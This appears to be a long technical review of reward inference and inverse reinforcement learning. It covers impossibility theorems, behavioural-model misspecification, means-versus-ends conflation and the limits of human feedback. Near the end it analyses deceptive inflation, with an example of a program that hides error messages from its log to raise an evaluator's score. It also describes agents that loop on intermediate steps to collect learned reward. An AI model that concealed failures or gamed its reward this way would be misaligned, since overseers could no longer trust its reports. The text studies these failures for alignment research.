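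More games would not settle the question. They could help the observer tell a poor player who wants to win from a strong player who wants to lose, because the poor player captures knights when it is safe and sometimes wins, whereas the strong player almost never does. But they could not distinguish the poor player from one who wants to lose, looks only one move ahead, and wrongly thinks that capturing pieces brings defeat closer, because these two would make the same move in every position. The second player is implausible, but the record of moves provides no evidence against her.

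### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann proved how general this problem is in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018). Their conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018), focuses on whether preferring simple explanations would help.

Both papers start from a Markov decision process without its reward function. Possible rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks one action in each state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so an agent with planner p and reward R follows the policy p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors, and a behavioural model is the observer's guess at that planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

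The observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation would add nothing. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward.

The planner in this proof is silly because it ignores the reward, but excluding it wouldn't help much. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so with three candidate rewards and 1,000 possible policies, there are 1,000³, or a billion, planners. For each reward, a million of them produce the observed policy. So if an observer initially considers all planners equally likely, seeing the policy won't change its probabilities for the three rewards.

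In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

The observer can't calculate this without its prior probabilities for the planners, P(p), which observing π doesn't provide. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this need for a prior to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

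### How badly a helper could go wrong

People often want to know someone's reward so that they can act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger of getting it wrong by regret, which is the best value a helper could have achieved under the person's reward minus the value it did achieve. They prove that for any policy the helper chooses, there is a reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward.

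To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between the best achievable value, b, and the worst, w. The helper's policy earns a value v between them. If the person's reward is R, the regret is b − v. If it is −R, every value changes sign, so the best achievable value is −w, the helper earns −v, and the regret is v − w. These two regrets add up to b − w, so at least one of them is at least half of b − w. No policy can have a regret larger than b − w under any reward, because no reward has a wider gap. Since every reward is compatible with every policy, the person's behaviour can't rule out either R or −R.

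Suppose a helper takes over a chess game for the player and is good enough to force any result. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Winning gives a regret of 0 if the player wanted to win and 2 if she wanted to lose. A draw gives a regret of 1 either way, and no other result guarantees a smaller regret.

This bound describes the worst case, however unlikely that case is. A helper who is almost certain that the player wants to win should play to win. The theorem implies only that the helper can't have become almost certain from the player's moves alone.

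### Why more environments need not help

Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn a rational agent's reward by changing its environment. This may not work if the planner is unknown, because a planner that can be any function could treat every environment differently. Behaviour in one environment would then reveal nothing about behaviour in another.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They point out that this assumption still does not determine whether the person is pursuing a reward or its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the reversed planner, which responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment.

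In the two-room world, a rational agent that wants to be in B uses the door, and switches to the detour when someone blocks the door. An agent that hates being in B and always does what is worst for itself behaves the same way. Blocking the door distinguished the true reward from one that differed by potential shaping, but no change to the rooms can distinguish two agents when both the reward and the way of choosing actions are reversed.

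### Why simplicity need not help either

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't get around this impossibility result, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Similar results, known as No Free Lunch theorems, usually no longer apply once simple hypotheses get more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy π but don't explain it, as well as the reversed pair. Applied to the losing chess player, these are:

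| Planner | Reward | What the player would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and plays these moves anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She likes each move for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes each move she makes, and makes it for that reason |
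| Reversed: −p | −R | She wants to lose and is bad at losing |

The greedy pair resembles the log-probability reward, which also just restates the policy as a list of likes.

These pairs need few extra bits because the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R) already contains all the information about the behaviour, since applying p to R gives π. For the indifferent pair, one more instruction turns π into a planner that ignores its input, and another sets the reward to zero. For the greedy pair, the reward needs a line that returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and the planner needs a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair, and the reversed pair adds two minus signs to the original pair (p, R).

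If these additions never take more than c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. For example, if the simplest pair took a million bits and c were 200, none of the degenerate pairs would need more than 1,000,200 bits. The reversed pair is at most c bits longer or shorter than the original, because reversing a pair twice gives back the original.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward, and every other pair needs a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the additions above are short. They leave the exact limit on c to intuition, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Requiring the additions to be short is a mild assumption for ordinary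 programming languages, where finding a maximum takes a few lines.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Counting running time need not rule out the greedy pair either. A naive program has to run π once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner that can read the reward's source code can detect that the reward is built from π and run π just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

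### What is proved and what is argued

The compatibility theorem and the regret bound have full proofs. So do the claims that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the reversed pair is about as complex as the original, given a language with a small enough c. Whether a particular language's c is small enough is a matter of judgement.

These results don't show that an observer who prefers simplicity would choose a degenerate pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the correct pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones were 200 bits longer, the observer would favour the correct pair by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. The argument that the observer would choose wrongly also requires the correct pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and describe their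 arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

One of these arguments is that a correct account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant information such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for products. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

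Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study by Miller gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, without success.

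These are good reasons to think that a complete account of a person's rationality is complicated, but weaker reasons to think that simplicity can never separate sensible explanations from absurd ones. People who disagree about the Allais paradox can still agree that most chess players want to win. The conjecture also concerns humans and may fail for simpler agents. The shortest description of a strong chess program's moves might be "search for moves that lead to checkmate", which already amounts to a planner and a reward. In that case the degenerate pairs would be longer.

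The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it is a serious rival even without the conjecture. "Maximise" takes about as many bits as "minimise", and "win" about as many as "lose", so even for the chess program, simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer the right pair.

### Assumptions about how people plan

Observers therefore need what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't come from observation alone. One such assumption, Boltzmann rationality, rules out the reversed pairs because it makes better actions more likely, but it treats all mistakes as random noise.

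Assuming that mistakes are random causes problems when they are systematic. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who assumes only random mistakes cannot tell which, but one who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take can choose the first explanation.

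Other researchers have built more detailed assumptions about mistakes into their models. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) allows for people who confuse their goal with a similar one, plan with limited resources, or take a different action from the one they intended. It gives losing at chess as an example of behaviour that models of nearly optimal agents can't explain. MIT News describes a method that infers how long a person plans before acting. In chess games between people, it inferred that stronger players planned for longer.

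That match with playing strength is evidence that the method measures something real about planning, but not that the players want to win, because a model with both the goal and the planner reversed would predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about earlier work by Evans and colleagues, which successfully inferred preferences by choosing among six planners. They note that none of the six was anti-rational, so the choice of planners had already excluded the worst ambiguity. They don't regard this as a fault, since any method has to assume something.

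Christiano points out the same need in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. A helper meant to do better than the person it learns from has to distinguish the good parts of that person's decisions from the bad, and he recommends that researchers pay particular attention to how they model people's mistakes. A chess program that only has to imitate a player doesn't need to make this distinction.

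### Learning the planner where the reward is known

An observer could learn how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias, from tasks in which it already knows what the person wants. Suppose the chess player enters a tournament with a large cash prize. If the observer can assume she wants to win there, it can learn how strong she is and what mistakes she tends to make. If she then plays far worse against her daughter, the observer has some reason to think she is losing on purpose.

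Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people with various biases moving around a small grid. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained the network on tasks with known rewards until its policies matched the observed ones. Then they kept the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards in other tasks until the network reproduced the behaviour there.

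Shah and colleagues also tried a version with no known rewards, which instead assumes that the person is close to optimal and encourages the network to plan well. Both versions had mixed results. Learning the planner could lead to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy hurt the results more than learning the planner helped. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases. Their result reflects the networks available in 2019, and they expected the method to improve as networks did.

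A better network would still depend on the observer knowing the reward in the training tasks and on the person planning the same way in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. The player may calculate carefully in a tournament but play on instinct at home, in which case she could lose to her daughter without meaning to.

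The observer also needs to limit how complicated the planner can be. If a planner can be any function, learning what it does with a reward for winning reveals nothing about what it would do with a reward for losing. Shah and colleagues handle this by favouring a simple network. They say that, despite the impossibility theorem, their method "does not obviously fail", but they don't claim it is certain to find the true reward.

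### Shared priors, speech and internal structure

People routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. The impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observing behaviour. A program could try to use the same assumptions.

Agreement between observers doesn't prove that they are right. We have some reason to trust people's judgements of each other, since people have similar minds, but this reason is weaker when the agent is an animal or a machine. Evolution is another possible source of assumptions, because some apparent biases may be efficient shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which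 they say is certainly false.

An observer could also ask the player whether she wanted to win. But her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the observer needs a model of how it depends on what she wants. Suppose the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to have wanted to win or to lose, and assumes that people answer truthfully 80% of the time. If she says she wanted to win, it should assign an 80% probability to that. If it instead assumes that people answer truthfully only 20% of the time, it should conclude from the same answer that she probably wanted to lose.

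In a discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Stuart Armstrong, 2016), Paul Christiano points out that researchers would normally specify in advance how people's statements depend on their preferences. He agrees that such a model is very difficult to write, but says that people who work on inverse reinforcement learning expect to write one that is good enough. In his reply, Armstrong gives the example of someone forced at gunpoint to say that they are maximally happy. A sensible observer concludes that the person is lying, while an observer who assumes the person is perfectly rational concludes that they like being threatened.

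Armstrong and Mindermann describe a less extreme case, in which an advertisement persuades someone to buy a product. The buyer may have already wanted such a product and learned about it from the advertisement, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted. A seller who assumes people are always rational will count every sale as proof that the customer is better off.

Looking inside the agent provides a different kind of evidence. The theorem requires only that p(R) produces the right behaviour, however the agent computes it. If a chess program contains a function that scores positions and a search for moves with high scores, that function is a natural candidate for its reward. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, provided the observer requires an explanation to match the program's internal computation as well as its moves.

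But even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not identify a reward. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay by Armstrong, describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to keep pressing the first of two buttons, and to change buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch, until it shuts down. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch interfering, or the second, with the switch setting it free. Or it might want to press whichever button the switch indicates. Nothing inside the agent is a score or a goal, so the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as interference.

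### Separating beliefs from preferences

False beliefs cause a similar problem, even when the agent reasons correctly from them. The losing chess player might be a strong player who wants to win but believes her opponent won't notice the checkmate. In the two-room world, an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes has to infer the four rewards, four probabilities for where the agent thinks each action leads, and possibly the discount factor.

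Econometricians usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and needs to infer only the rewards. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and point out that it is also implicit in newer methods that learn from recorded outcomes without estimating probabilities.

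An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and others, in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and others use players' serve directions to infer how the players think each direction affects their chances of winning.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a single point decides the game, and the server is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and serves to the left 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the two serves differ in value to the server by about 1/10. Since only winning matters, the server must think that serving left raises the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. If, in the records, both directions win equally often, the observer can conclude that this belief is wrong.

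An observer who assumed rational expectations would assume the server knows that both directions win equally often, and would explain the habit as a preference for serving left worth 0.1 of a game. The same record of serves is consistent with both explanations.

Even when the reward is known, an observer can infer only the difference between the two beliefs from the record. The server might put the chances at 70% and 60%, or at 60% and 50%. Anderson and colleagues had to limit the forms the beliefs could take in order to recover them, and they argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally. Their assumption about the reward is much more plausible in professional tennis than in most of life, though a server might still save energy or hide a favourite serve for a more important game.

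Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work distinguishes false beliefs from an inability to find the best action. A tennis player who serves left too often may misjudge the odds, or may know the odds and fail to act on them.

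## Theorems on observers who use the wrong model of the agent

Any behavioural model of a person will be at least slightly wrong. Some errors leave the inferred reward function as useful as before, but others that look just as small can reverse it.

### Taking a means for an end

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant watches her to learn what she likes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives two explanations for her choice. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are good for her. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, which she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants only as a means to health. An assistant that correctly infers this would look for a healthier ice cream, whereas one that infers she likes vegetables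 would cook them more often.

In a Markov decision process, this is the difference between the reward of a state and its value. Room A in the two-room world gives no reward, but its value is 9 because its door leads to B. An observer who sees an agent make an effort to reach a room like A might conclude that the agent likes the room itself.

Marklund and colleagues write r for the true reward, which depends only on the state, and r̂ for the inferred one. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. The value V(s) is then the extra total reward that an optimal agent can expect if it starts in s, compared with earning its long-run average from the first step. The inferred reward conflates reward with value if, apart from adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number,

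r̂(s) = (1 − κ)r(s) + κV(s).

The degree of conflation, κ, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At κ = 1, the observer entirely mistakes value for reward.

Marklund and colleagues show with a small example that rewarding an AI system for the steps on the way to a goal can lead to the worst possible behaviour, rather than guiding the system along the route a person would take.

### A climber who stays on the slope

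The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". One can picture a climber who waits in a valley for good weather, spends a cold day on the slope and then has a day at the summit. The slope is the instrumental goal and the summit is the terminal goal.

| State | Reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | The slope with probability ε, otherwise the valley | The valley |
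| Slope | −1 | The summit | The slope |
| Summit | M | The valley | The valley |

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A climber who always moves waits 100 days on average for good weather, so a full round takes 102 days and brings a reward of −1 + 100 = 99. That is about 0.97 a day, the best possible average. A climber who goes up to the slope and stays there gets −1 a day, the worst possible.

The slope nevertheless has a high value, because the summit is only a day away. If the valley has a value of 0, the slope has a value of −1 + 100 − 2 × 0.97 ≈ 97.06 and the summit one of about 99.03. Suppose an AI system now plans the climber's days, using a reward function that conflates reward with value to some degree:

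| κ | Inferred average from staying on the slope | Inferred average from always moving | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.97 | Keeps going to the summit |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Keeps going to the summit |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays on the slope |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | Stays on the slope |

The system behaves perfectly until κ reaches just over 2%, and above that the climber spends every day in the cold. A small error is enough because the climber can be on the slope every day but at the summit on at most one day in 102. A modest mistaken reward for the slope, collected daily, adds up to more than a large reward collected about three times a year. When ε is small and M is large, the switch happens at a κ of roughly ε + 1/M, so the system can tolerate less conflation when the goal is rarer and more valuable.

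The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the inferred reward has a true average of −1. The proof uses cautious bounds. For a κ of at least 3%, it requires M to be above 10,000, whereas the table shows that 100 can be enough.

No degree of conflation is therefore safe in every environment. But the error is this severe only in environments that contain two kinds of state. States of the first kind, like the summit, have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. States of the second kind, like the slope, have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average. If the climber could stay at the summit, a slightly conflated reward would still lead there.

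Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many complex environments with these properties, but their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Experiments are needed to find out how many real tasks resemble the climb.

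### How people's comparisons produce the error

Developers often learn a reward function by showing people two short stretches of behaviour and asking which they prefer. A common algorithm assumes that people compare the total reward within each stretch. But someone choosing between two cars also thinks about how each will age. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a person adds the value of the state in which each stretch ends:

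P(first preferred) = σ(rewards₁ + V(end₁) − rewards₂ − V(end₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the climber compares two one-day stretches that both start on the slope, one ending at the summit and the other on the slope. The reward for the starting state cancels, and the two end states differ in value by only 1.97, so by this formula the climber picks the summit about 88% of the time. The algorithm infers from this 88% that the rewards differ by 1.97, when they actually differ by 101. It will likewise infer, from a comparison between reaching the slope and remaining in the valley, that a day on the slope is 97 better than a day in the valley.

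The second theorem states that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the inferred reward equals V plus a constant, which is complete conflation. The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, where the system then always ends up with an average of −1 if M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 1.01, so the summit need not be especially rewarding. These two theorems cover only single steps. With longer stretches, the algorithm recovers a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment follows in that case too.

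The person in this model knows the value of every state exactly and makes mistakes according to a precise formula. With a gap of 97, the climber would choose the valley about once in 10⁴² comparisons, so no real data set would be large enough to show the size of the gap. But the system would still stay on the slope if the algorithm learned only a rough estimate, such as that the slope is 5 better than the valley and the summit is 2 better than the slope.

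There is evidence that people do not always answer this way. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others, which found that people's feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available. This quantity, the advantage, is Q(s, a) − V(s). On the slope, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of −1.97, so a system that took advantages for rewards would keep going to the summit. Two evaluators who both think ahead can thus lead the same algorithm to very different results. Knox and others showed in 2024 that using exact advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policy, as potential shaping does, but in their experiments agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

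### Where it may already have happened

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Ibarz and others in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game fits both conditions because the agent can't return to the goal, since completing the level ends the game, but it can stay on the rung indefinitely. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which supports this explanation.

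A similar loop in another game, *Private Eye*, may have a different cause. The agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward included credit for almost catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate error. An agent's endless repetition of an early step therefore doesn't prove that someone mistook a means for an end.

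People make the same error when they write rewards by hand. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. Potential shaping prevents such loops because the rewards it adds cancel out over each loop.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A reward function learned from comparisons of their transcripts might assign value to the short exercises in themselves. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the system could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A developer would notice and correct this behaviour, but the system might then start repeating another intermediate step.

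### Which errors an observer can afford

The algorithm that misreads the climber has a misspecified behavioural model because it assumes people ignore the future when they actually take it into account. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general definition of when such an error is harmless.

Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes and g the one the agent really follows. An agent with reward R* produces the policy g(R*), and the observer looks for a reward R_H such that f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to this misspecification if R_H is equivalent to R* for every R* and every R_H that fits. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct.

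Here, calling the two reward functions "equivalent" can mean that they have the same optimal policies or, more strongly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Both meanings apply to one particular environment.

Suppose an observer watches the careful delivery robot, whose β is 1, but assumes a β of 2. The observer estimates the differences between routes from how often the robot takes each one, and its estimates are half the true values. It thinks the window route beats the short route by 1.5 minutes instead of 3, and the plain route by 0.5 instead of 1, but it still ranks the routes correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that, for Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models, an observer with the wrong noise level still ranks all policies correctly, and a wrong noise level is the only error for which this is guaranteed.

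The observer can get the ranking right and still misunderstand the robot's motives. If it knows that each minute counts as one unit, its halved differences imply that a breakage is as bad as losing 50 minutes and that the view is worth −0.5. It therefore underestimates how careful the robot is and concludes that the robot slightly dislikes the view. This makes no difference in the present building, but if the risk changes, the observer may predict the wrong route, as in the earlier case of the moved vase.

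An observer that only needs the right optimal policies can tolerate more errors in its model of the agent. The Boltzmann-rational model then works for any pattern of mistakes, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, the robot might wander into the short corridor much more often than the formula predicts. This result covers people who only slip up now and then, but not the chess player who looks one move ahead, because in some positions her most likely move is a blunder.

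It doesn't cover entropy-maximising agents either. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection would cause serious problems. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality could conclude that the traveller likes direct trains for their own sake.

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. The careful robot with β = 1 takes each of the three routes at least occasionally, so an observer who believes it is perfectly rational must conclude that all three are equally good. A model can tolerate an error only if it uses some detail of the behaviour that doesn't affect the answer. The frequencies in a Boltzmann-rational policy fix the scale of the reward, which has no effect on the ranking. The optimality model uses only the set of best actions, so any error in that set changes the answer.

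| Observer's model | Wrong noise level | Other patterns of random mistakes | Wrong discount factor or transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| Boltzmann rationality | Ranking of policies stays right | Optimal policies stay right if the best actions remain the most likely | Not tolerated |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Ranking of policies stays right | No simple rule | Not tolerated |

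### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions. Simply comparing their numbers would be misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its numbers greatly but leads to the same choices. If a reward function consists of tiny numbers, its exact opposite is numerically close but leads to opposite choices.

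STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", measures the distance between two reward functions. It first replaces each function with a standard version, which is the same for any two functions that differ only by potential shaping or by changes to the rewards of single outcomes that leave each action's average reward unchanged. It then divides this version by its overall size to remove differences of scale. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the results. It is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies in the same order and 1 for exact opposites.

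When the agent repeatedly faces a single choice, the standard version is the utilities minus their average. The careful robot's utilities of −10, −7 and −8 become −1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, and the view-loving robot's −4, −1 and −8 become 0.33, 3.33 and −3.67. After scaling, the distance between the two robots' utilities is about 0.61, even though both robots like the window route best. The utilities inferred by the observer with the wrong β are at distance 0 from the robot's true utilities, because they differ only in scale and by a constant.

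Skalse and Abate prove that this distance limits how much someone can lose, relative to the range of possible outcomes, by following one reward function when the other is true. They also prove that when the distance is large, some choice between policies leads to a large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. But the distance depends on the environment, so the observer with the wrong β can infer a reward function that is at a distance of 0 from the true one in one building and farther from it in another.

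### Tiny errors about the world or about patience

An observer may have the right kind of behavioural model but be slightly wrong about the transition probabilities or the agent's discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models can then guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error. A distance of 0.5 is large, corresponding to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. The result for discounting requires only that actions in the environment have some effect on what happens next.

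They illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid. On a dry floor, a robot that moves right lands on the next square to the right. On a slippery floor, it is equally likely to land there or on either of the two squares diagonally to the right. One reward function gives 1 for landing on any of these three squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones. Both give the opposite amounts for the matching squares on the left. On a slippery floor, the two functions are indistinguishable, because under either one moving right earns 1 on average and moving left earns −1. On a dry floor, the first rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left. An observer who sees the robot move right on a dry floor, but believes the floor is slippery, could infer the second function.

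The same thing can happen if the observer imagines only a 1% chance of slipping. The diagonal squares would then need a reward of 199, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. The behaviour is consistent with this motive, but it is a strange one, with an enormous reward for something that almost never happens. The theorem gives no guarantee because it allows every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis carries over when the observer considers only some reward functions. How much protection this gives depends on which functions remain, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often an ordinary algorithm would choose such a reward.

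Errors about patience work in a similar way. Suppose the agent in the two-room world has a discount factor of 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. The observer would expect potential shaping with a factor of 0.90 to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, even with a function h that gives B a value of 1,000. But the agent discounts at 0.91, so the shaping terms don't quite cancel. This leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in B, where the true reward is only 1. An agent with the shaped reward and the real discount factor would take the detour to delay reaching B.

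This case also needs an extreme shaping function, but observers are likely to get the discount factor wrong. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and much evidence suggests that no single discount factor describes how people value delayed rewards.

Even an observer with a perfect model has to estimate the policy from a limited sample. An agent with β = 1 that values one action 0.02 more than another chooses the better action 50.5% of the time. If it does so in only 49.5% of the observed cases, the observer infers exactly the opposite preference, a reward at a distance of 1 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, can rule out such reversals. They add that their proof concerns only rewards close to zero, which are unlikely in practice.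 An agent this close to indifference also loses little, on its own reward scale, from such a mistake.

These theorems establish which errors come with a guarantee and which don't. To measure how much harm an error usually does, researchers need simulations, in which they know the true reward.

### What the evaluator cannot see

An observer can also go wrong by assuming that a person judging an AI system's behaviour knew everything relevant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the observer is an algorithm and the agents are people who compare examples of what a system did. The algorithm infers from their choices what they want, but they often see only a log, a transcript or a final screen.

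Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, an evaluator who sees an observation o forms a belief B(h | o) about the full history h that produced it. If G(h) is the return, the total reward of that history, the evaluator judges the observation by its expected return:

Σ B(h | o)G(h), where the sum runs over all possible histories h.

Suppose a program installs software. A successful installation is worth 10 to the evaluator and a failed one −10. When the program shows its full log, the evaluator can see whether the installation worked. When it suppresses error messages, the log is blank, and the evaluator believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The evaluator therefore scores a blank log as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If only half of the installations work, the program can raise its average score from 0 to 6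 by hiding the errors, without making any more installations succeed. An algorithm that treats the evaluator's scores as the true reward will train the program to do this.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a system gives up too much to make its good behaviour visible. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback always produces at least one of these problems.

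An algorithm given the evaluator's exact beliefs can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. The comparisons show that a blank log is worth 6, which fits an evaluator for whom a hidden success is worth 10 and a hidden failure −10. It also fits one for whom a hidden success is worth 5 and a hidden failure 10, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. These evaluators assign opposite values to hidden failures, but no number of comparisons between logs can distinguish them. In general, the feedback can't reveal any change to the returns that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form.

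Further assumptions about the reward can resolve this ambiguity. If the evaluator cares only about whether the software works, the visible logs show that success is worth 10 and failure −10, and the same values must apply when the log is blank. If the evaluator also minds concealment, the ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues show that feedback sometimes determines the returns up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases the ambiguity cannot be eliminated.

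This correction requires a model of what evaluators believe. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose building one and using it to interpret evaluators' feedback. Because an exact model is hard to obtain, they introduce a looser requirement called covering, which roughly means that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the judgements that the evaluator's real beliefs would lead to. They suggest using large pretrained AI models to construct it.

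A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can lead the algorithm to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the algorithm has the correct value of 10 for a hidden success, but assumes the evaluator gives a blank log only a 50% chance of success. To explain the score of 6, it must infer that a hidden failure is worth 2, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. It would then train the program as if the evaluator liked hidden failures. The theorems don't give the right percentage, so someone has to find out what evaluators believe when they see a blank log.

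## Simulations in which the observed agent is biased or still learning

An agent that is still learning does some things only to find out what happens. An observer who assumes the agent already knows what each action yields will mistake these trials for preferences.

### Two plays on two slot machines

Suppose a learner has two plays in total on a pair of slot machines, or "arms", and each payout is worth 1. It knows that arm A pays with probability 0.55. For arm B, it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects B to pay 0.50 per play.

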